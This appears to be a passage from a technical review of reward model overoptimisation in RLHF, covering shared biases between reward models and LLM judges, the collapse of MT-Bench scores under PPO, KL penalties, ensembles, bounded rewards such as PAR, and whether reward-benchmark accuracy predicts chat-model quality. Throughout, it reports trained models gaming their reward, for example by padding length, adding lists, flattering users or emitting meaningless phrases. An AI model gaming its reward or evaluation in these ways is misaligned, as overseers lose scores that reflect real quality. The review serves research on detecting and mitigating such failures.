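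Favouritism can also change during a training run. Li and colleagues replaced some of the judge's answers in the training data with human-written text or answers from other models. The leakage score rose with the share of the judge's answers, with no threshold below which it disappeared. A developer who adds GPT-4 answers halfway through training would therefore raise later checkpoints' grades from a GPT-4 judge for a reason unrelated to quality.

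Neighbouring checkpoints differ little in quality, so a small change in bias can decide which one scores higher. If quality improves by 0.05 MT-Bench points between two checkpoints while the bias falls by 0.1, the better checkpoint gets the lower score. A reward model with the same bias would also rank them wrongly. Biases that rise with the reward score are the most dangerous in RLHF, because training increases them.

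### Reducing shared errors

A developer can control for length by comparing models at equal answer length, usually by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the models and the difference in length, then calculating the verdict for a difference of zero. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length, but the standard MT-Bench score does not. Applying such a correction to both the reward score and the grade also tests for a shared bias. In the simple model, if the bias were entirely due to length, holding length fixed would leave a correlation between them of 0.50 when quality varies and zero when it doesn't.

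Length is partly a sign of quality, though, so correcting for it can remove real differences in quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, and that the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (word pieces). It also cites a study in which training a model to exploit a reward model's preference for either length or flattery made its answers both longer and more flattering. Correcting for one bias may therefore push a chat model towards another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the size of the length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may fail for another.

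Fein and colleagues correct the reward model directly. They record its internal activations for padded and concise versions of the same correct answers and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then subtract the component along that direction from each new answer's activations before the last layer calculates the score. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell in average strength from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five models picked answers with a higher length-corrected win rate. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for flattery because removing the flattery component also removed the reward models' ability to agree with users who were right.

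Using a judge from another family reduces favouritism, but the judge should also be unrelated to the models that wrote the chat model's training data and to the model that labelled the reward model's pairs. A GPT judge is therefore a poor check on a Starling-type reward model, even if the chat model comes from a different company. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama suggests that different families can have similar preferences, so a developer should verify that the new judge disagrees with the old one on some answers. A panel of judges makes the score less dependent on any one family. In Hy-MultiTurn, one model's score differed by 8.7 percentage points between judges, but the three judges ranked the models almost identically (Spearman correlations of at least 0.98).

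Telling the judge to be fair does little to reduce its bias toward related models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labeled pairs, some from MT-Bench, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer than wrongly preferred the other one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points with the original prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to counter the bias. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

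Only human checks can reveal an error that every automatic measure shares. The sample sent to human raters should include answers on which the reward model and the judge agree, because an error they share doesn't show up as a disagreement. Developers tend to send the answers on which the two disagree, since one of them must be wrong. The raters should not know which model wrote an answer or how the judge graded it. Some pairs of answers should differ clearly in length or tone, where a shared bias would have the most effect.

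Such checks need more comparisons than MT-Bench provides. In the study by Devanathan and colleagues, one model won 58% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. A developer needs about 320 comparisons with a winner to have an 80% chance of confirming a true advantage of that size at the 5% significance level. If a third end in ties, as in that study, the developer needs about 470 comparisons in total, about three times the 160 answers that a model gives on MT-Bench.

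## When raising the reward score stops raising MT-Bench

Best-of-n sampling and RLHF select for both quality and whatever the reward model overrates, so MT-Bench scores can rise less than the reward score, stop rising, or fall.

### Mild selection

Suppose reward and quality are jointly normal across a chat model's possible answers to one prompt, with a correlation of 0.6. An answer whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean is then, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The highest reward among 16 random answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the answer with the highest reward raises expected quality by 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06 standard deviations.

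| Answers drawn (n) | Gain in reward (SD) | Gain in quality (SD) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.91 |

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution, and it is zero when the distribution hasn't changed. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n.

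The reward increasingly overstates the gain as n grows, but quality keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the reward is quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, the share of any reward gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This share is the square of the correlation, or 36% in the example. The other 64% of the gain is error that happened to favour the chosen answers. The table shows 60% rather than 36% because it gives each gain in its own standard deviations, and the reward's standard deviation is larger.

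An inaccurate reward therefore isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the extreme example of a reward that equals quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are still ranked perfectly, so best-of-n can't make them worse. The same paper notes that a flawed reward can also make quality decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on which answers the errors favour.

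### What makes quality fall

If a reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, selecting more strongly for reward would never lower quality. The errors of real reward models depart from these assumptions in several ways.

One problem is that selection and training produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same data. They started with five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. During RLHF, the reward models' rankings of the chat model's answers diverged further, especially when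 the KL penalty was weak.

Training also amplifies features that the reward model associates with good answers. In the dialogue data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After RLHF with several of the reward models, about 50% of answers were. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual consistency, the chat model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims can get fewer wrong.

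Some of the resulting answers are plainly bad. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues, gives two examples from PPO training. One model produced a meaningless string of ornate technical phrases when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace. Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but described beaches and hotels at length without comparing prices.

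Quality can fall even when the errors are zero on average and never extreme, if some kinds of answers have larger errors than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, but for the ordinary answers in between it includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Average quality is 0.74 for answers with a reward above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.34 for those above 3. It falls this low because about 97% of the answers with a reward above 3 are ordinary ones with large positive errors.

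Errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated rewards with errors at different reward levels. When the errors fell among high-reward answers, the win rate looked acceptable at low KL divergence but collapsed as KL grew. When the reward ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly and misgraded the rest, the win rate quickly approached the best possible as KL grew.

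### Heavy-tailed errors

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the chat model and its starting point, to keep the two close. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t points is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A chat model that gives such answers 0.5% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, gains at least about 5 points of average reward at a KL of 0.07. If it instead gives answers with errors above 100,000, it needs them only 0.005% of the time for the same gain, at a KL of about 0.001. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the answers become more extreme and rarer, while the gain stays the same. The model's average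 quality also stays about the same, because almost all its answers are unchanged. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 5 points would take a KL of 12.5.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if error and quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. How the errors are distributed and how they relate to quality therefore matter more than their average size.

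The tested reward models seemed light-tailed. Scores from the Starling-7B reward model for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random text. A search for token strings that Starling overrates also found little to exploit. A chat model that used the best string in 1% of its answers would reach a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the distribution of rewards is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

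### How much training before quality peaks

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as training continues, but this required far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies for the gold model's score.

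They optimised a chat model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With d as the square root of KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α describes the early gain and β the rate at which the gain erodes. Both parameters depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted only after all the data were collected.

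The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

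The peak in reinforcement learning is hard to predict because its position depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL of about 55. If β is 0.25 instead, the peak moves to d = 4.1, or a KL of about 16. A modest error in estimating β could therefore lead a developer to train far past the peak.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, in which the target falls while the proxy keeps rising. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger chat model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit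 for the other.

The target in these experiments was another reward model, the gold model, rather than people or MT-Bench. The gold model may share errors with the proxies. Gao and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on overoptimisation. An MT-Bench score could peak earlier or later than the gold score, depending on which of the proxy's errors the LLM judge shares.

Kwa and colleagues think the decline in gold scores probably came from errors related to quality, as in the example with ordinary answers, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the models they tested.

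Other kinds of rewards show a similar rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers against a list of criteria. On a medical test outside the training data, the target score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%.

### A collapse on MT-Bench

Fu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) provide the most direct evidence about MT-Bench. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, first on example answers and then with PPO. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They saved ten checkpoints per method during one pass through the data. For 256 test prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's.

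Under plain PPO, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass, the MT-Bench score, also graded by DeepSeek-V3, had fallen from 4.56 to 1.93. The model's AlpacaEval answers had grown from an average of 899 characters to 2,008, and its length-corrected win rate against the starting model was 0.1%.

The team also tested eight ways to prevent this. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the reward of a reference answer, generated by the starting model, from the reward of the new answer and applies the sigmoid function to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference.

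| Training method | First turn | Second turn | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 5.15 | 3.98 | 4.56 | 899 |
| Plain PPO | 2.15 | 1.70 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| PAR | 5.81 | 4.31 | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| Minmax: reward rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 5.75 | 4.01 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| LSC: log-sigmoid of the reward minus a high reference reward | 5.54 | 4.10 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
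| WARM: average of five reward models' weights | 5.53 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Meanstd: reward standardised by its running mean and spread | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Reg: extra penalty term when training the reward model | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| ODIN: reward model with its length-related part removed | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Clip: reward cut off one standard deviation from its running mean | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 3,096 |

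The five models that collapsed did badly on both turns. The four that improved gained an average of 0.51 points on the first turn but only 0.12 on the second. WARM even scored slightly lower on the second turn than the starting model. The gains may have carried over poorly because the reward covers one answer at a time and doesn't depend on how well that answer prepares for a follow-up.

The second-turn differences are too small to rank the methods, though. Each turn has only 80 grades, so with the values assumed earlier for checkpoint comparisons, the difference between two models on one turn has a 95% margin of about ±0.42 points. Only the first-turn gains of PAR and Minmax exceed that margin, and those two methods' scores are too close to rank.

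The MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results also conflicted for LSC. Its MT-Bench score was 0.26 points above the starting model's, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 47.6%, slightly worse than the starting model. Its answers were the longest among the four models that improved on MT-Bench, so part of its MT-Bench gain may have come from length.

ODIN's answers scored only 1.36 even though they were four times as long as the starting model's, so the judge's preference for long answers did not hide the collapse. Biases shared by the reward model and the judge are probably more dangerous earlier in training, when longer answers are still coherent and may seem like an improvement.

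### Before and after the breakdown

Fu and colleagues compared the win rate that the reward model predicted with the one that DeepSeek-V3 reported, and the two matched well until the predicted rate reached about 80%. Above that, higher predictions were a poor guide to actual quality. If every answer had the same lead over its reference answer, 80% would correspond to a lead of about 1.4 reward points. A developer who had checked the reward against DeepSeek-V3's judgments early in training would have found good agreement and could wrongly have expected it to last.

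In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as judge. Under plain PPO, Gemma2-2B declined gradually after about 10,000 steps. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B first gained reward while getting worse, and then their rewards collapsed too. Qwen3-4B-Base, however, improved gradually with or without PAR. Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive, but they did not test this.

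The training algorithm also matters. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a second network to predict rewards, was usually more stable than PPO. With Llama3.1-8B, however, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising. PAR reduced the decline, leaving the win rate near 62%. DPO, which doesn't use a reward model during training, reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, plain GRPO finished slightly ahead of PAR, 84% to 81%.

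Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, GPT-5-nano, but they checked only part of the study. Two of the researchers independently compared 200 pairs of answers, each with one answer from Gemma2-2B trained with PAR and one from the starting model. They gave the trained model win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with the judge on about 75%. The check covers none of the collapsed runs, and a different judge graded MT-Bench. The check also combines all the checkpoints, so it can't show whether people would have seen the same rise and fall during training.

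MT-Bench scores rose after PPO in the HelpSteer2 and *Taming Overconfidence* experiments described earlier, so PPO does not always lower them. But a strong starting model may have little to gain from preference training. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 8.3 before further training, and none of 26 versions, trained with 13 methods on two datasets, scored higher. These methods learned from preference pairs without PPO, so MT-Bench scores can stall without the kind of collapse that Fu and colleagues saw.

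### KL penalties

When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B for two passes, increasing the KL penalty λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but raised the win rate. Gao and colleagues, however, found that at any given KL, the penalty let the proxy score rise higher but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

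A penalty strong enough to prevent a decline can also limit the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of λ = 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

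The right penalty also differs between models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used values from 0.005 to 0.1 for four small models. Even a value that usually works can fail in one run, so one good run doesn't show that a penalty is safe. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) trained a model with five random seeds at the best KL setting it found. The median win rate against the starting model was 51.5%, but one run had a win rate of only 11.9%. With a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, all the win rates were between 52.0% and 54.0%.

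A low KL does not guarantee that a model is still improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model over the first 45 of 476 training steps. KL stayed below 0.01 and the reward rose, but accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the test was small, but the decline was much clearer by the end of the full run, at 43 percentage points on 320 questions.

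### Ensembles and averaged reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models so that one model's errors have less influence. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline when each answer was given the lowest score from any of the reward models, or when disagreement between the models was penalized. Averaging the models' scores failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong, because one model's large error can still raise the average. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, which reduced quality almost not at all.

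Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with the starting model's. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds. Under RLHF, however, quality still fell in some runs.

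The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the dialogue experiment, the ensemble raised the share of answers with lists to about 50%, as several of its members did individually. A disagreement penalty doesn't help in such cases, because the reward models agree. Bai and colleagues' pair of reward models had the same weakness.

Target scores from a reward model can hide the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a smaller decline when they evaluated the trained models with a larger reward model that had learned from the same data than when they used an LLM judge that had not. Coste and colleagues used only a gold reward model for their main results, so they may have missed errors that model shared with the ensemble.

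The reward models in a Bradley–Terry ensemble also need a common scale. Otherwise, the lowest of five scores may be lowest only because its model has the lowest offset for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one, so it takes less compute than running them all. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, it kept the MT-Bench score at 4.73 after one pass. Its win rate fell during a second pass, so it delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

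### Bounded rewards

An upper limit on the reward stops a chat model from gaining endlessly from extreme answers. This rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe for heavy-tailed errors. Fu and colleagues found that lower limits reduced overoptimisation.

PAR also gradually reduces the incentive to raise the reward. When an answer's reward equals the reference answer's, another point of reward adds about 0.23 to the PAR score. When the answer is already 4 points ahead, another point adds about 0.01. The chat model therefore learns quickly at first, while the reward model is still reliable, and gains little from very high rewards later. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

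Over two passes through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of Minmax and WARM declined. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that it produces more good checkpoints, so choosing one is less risky. A developer who found the best plain PPO checkpoint might do almost as well.

Limiting the reward is not enough by itself. Clip limited the reward and still had the lowest MT-Bench score, perhaps because its limits rose with the average reward. Answers can also get worse without the reward becoming extreme. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward, from 0 to 1, measured how much its answer overlapped with the correct one. The reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

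Trying to remove a known bias can also fail. ODIN's reward model was designed to ignore length, but the chat model trained with it wrote the longest answers of all. The part of the score associated with length in the original data was removed, but new kinds of long answers evidently still scored well.

### Fresh reward models

Developers can also collect new preferences during training and update the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. In Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also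 reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

### Whether the reward curve shows when to stop

Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the peak distance, a reinforcement learning run has 85% of its maximum gain, but at twice the peak distance it has only 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and zero. But calculating the peak requires α and β, and estimating them requires scores on the target, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

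The reward curve alone can't reliably show when quality peaks. In the plain PPO runs, reward kept rising after quality began to fall. With Gemma2-9B, reward didn't drop until about step 2,600, roughly 1,100 steps after overoptimisation began. A flat curve is no more reliable, as the search agent's steady reward of 0.50 shows.

Fu and colleagues argue that with PAR, the training reward curve can be enough to choose a stopping point, because the win rate was still high when the reward levelled off. They have good reason to expect this, since the PAR score flattens as the reward model's predictions become unreliable. But they identified the rule in runs whose win rates they could already see, so it needs a test on new runs in which the developer chooses the stopping point before looking at the win rate. A setup like their GRPO run with Llama3.1-8B would be useful for this test, because the win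 rate in that run declined even with PAR.

Answer length is another warning sign, and it is easy to check. All five models that collapsed on MT-Bench more than doubled their average AlpacaEval answer length, while the four that improved lengthened their answers by 19% to 73%. The threshold would probably differ in other experiments, and length won't reveal every problem, since the models rewarded for factual consistency wrote less. A steady decline in the variety of answers is hard to interpret. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that variety fell continuously during a run whose performance first rose and then fell, so the decline did not show when performance began to fall.

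The developer therefore needs scores from outside the training loop. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) checked every 50 steps how often the training reward model and a gold reward model ranked the current chat model's answers in the same order. An LLM judge could replace the gold model. Falling agreement would be a warning even while the average reward looks good.

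Even scores from outside the reward model can miss the start of a decline. Fu and colleagues' win rates on 256 prompts are precise enough to show the drop from 68% to 52% under GRPO, but perhaps not its first few points. One MT-Bench run per checkpoint would easily show a fall from 4.56 to 1.93, but noise could hide a fall of 0.2 points.

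## Whether a reward model's test accuracy shows that it can be trusted

Developers usually choose a reward model by comparing candidates' accuracy on labelled answer pairs from a public benchmark such as RewardBench. This makes sense if training with a more accurate reward model produces a better chat model. Checking that takes a lot of work, because each reward model needs its own training run and somebody has to judge the results.

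### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the check with nine reward models and human voters. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each. Every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on each reward model's pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model had chosen the pairs. Chatbot Arena users compared the copies blind with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, and cast 12,190 votes.

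The first two measures in the table come from the team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. The team calculated each reward model's accuracy on single votes, excluding ties, and the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the chat model trained with it (95% interval) |
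|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
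| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The unaltered chat model scored 1178, with an interval of 1168 to 1187. The best copy scored 38 points higher, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55%. Only the top four copies were clearly better than the original, and the bottom four scored slightly below it. All nine reward models were popular and did well on RewardBench, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee even an improvement over the original.

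Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best. In the table, the two correlate at about 0.71, though with nine models the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.93. PPE's second part has 2,555 prompts from maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following tests whose answers a program can check. Average accuracy there correlates with the Arena scores at about 0.60. The correlation for the ranking of 20 models is about −0.05.

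Frick and colleagues reached 0.80 by giving more weight to the kinds of prompts on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a chat model can exploit the reward model's weakness in any one domain during training. This is plausible, but they compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best measure's score will be partly due to luck.

Much of the 0.71 correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which were the most accurate and produced the best chat models. The correlation among the other seven is about 0.28. InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy, but the chat models trained with them scored 28 points apart.

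A reward model can also raise its accuracy on votes by preferring longer answers. A baseline that scores answers by length alone agreed with 59.8% of the votes, more than OffsetBias did. Yet OffsetBias, whose developers had tried to remove such biases from its training data, clearly improved a chat model when used to train it.

### Why RewardBench failed to predict the votes

Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chat models after training. They argue that the answer pairs in RewardBench differ from the answers a reward model compares in training. Many of the pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and others contain deliberate errors. In training, the reward model has to choose among natural answers from a single chat model, and these can be much more alike.

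The choice of reward models probably contributed too. The team picked them partly for their high RewardBench scores, so their scores differed little, and other properties could easily outweigh those differences. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' scores on the original benchmark with their scores on its harder successor. The two were less closely related for other developers' models than for those the researchers had trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

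The comparison also favours PPE because its human votes and most of the training prompts come from the same pool of 50,000 Arena votes, and Arena users judged the trained models. PPE will probably predict less well for a developer with different prompts and users.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on the benchmark predict success in best-of-n sampling and in PPO.

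RewardBench 2 tested best-of-n selection with 113 reward models, some existing and some trained by the team. Each reward model picked from 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those benchmarks. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak chat model trained only on example answers. The team also tried stronger chat models, but too many of their 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to make a clear difference. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a setting where choosing well can improve results a lot.

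For PPO, they trained the same chat model with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. It scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
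| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, but trained only on a different set of prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across the first two groups, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with the PPO results at about 0.88, but nearly all of that correlation comes from the three bad reward models. Within the first group, the correlation is about −0.26, and the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. PPO with the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better chat model than PPO with the one that scored 68.5.

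The three reward models built on Llama were the best at picking answers but among the worst for training. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the chat model's result by only 0.4 points. A weaker KL penalty did not bring their training results up to those of the other reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the chat model, and that developers should copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading it.

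PPE's results show that this is not a general rule. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve the chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, did. The training method may explain the difference, since DPO learned once from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. The problem could also lie with the one base model that all three mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2 share.

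The PPO results also don't show whether a chat model gets worse late in training, because the team reports the best checkpoint from several training settings. The results show only how good a chat model can become with each reward model.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

If a reward model's errors followed a normal distribution, its accuracy would determine how well best-of-n works. When reward and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the reward model orders a random pair correctly with probability

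accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The correlation of 0.6 used earlier for best-of-n corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%. An accuracy of 82% corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, at which picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises expected quality by 0.84 × 1.77 = 1.49 standard deviations.

A second reward model could have the same 82% accuracy but make a different kind of error. Suppose the worst 10% of a chat model's answers contain an invented source, and the reward model scores these above all others but otherwise orders every pair correctly. It is wrong only when exactly one answer in the pair has an invented source, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. But among 16 answers, at least one has an invented source 81% of the time, and the reward model then picks one of these. Using it for best-of-n would therefore be harmful, even though the first reward model would be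 very useful for the same task.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how often equal accuracy hides such differences. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the target, or true measure of quality, and the other nine as proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much a chat model's target score rose when it was trained on the proxy and when it was trained on the target. If training on the target raises the score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy delivers 60% of the possible gain.

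Proxy accuracy had a Spearman correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies of similar accuracy could still deliver quite different shares. Under PPO, the most accurate proxy produced the best chat model in fewer than half the cases. Wen and colleagues also calculated how much overoptimisation to expect at a given accuracy if scores and errors were normally distributed, and found that it differed between reward models with similar accuracy.

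All ten reward models had the same base model and the same kind of label noise. Reward models from different developers can differ in more ways, so accuracy may be a weaker predictor in practice than it was here. The targets were also reward models, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so errors that the proxy and target share would not show up in the results.

In PPE, two widely used reward models, Starling-34B and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, were right on 62.9% and 62.4% of all votes. When the voter had preferred the shorter answer, Starling-34B was right on 39.2% and Skywork on 54.7%. A chat model trained with Starling-34B would therefore have more to gain from writing longer answers than one trained with Skywork, but overall accuracy does not show this difference.

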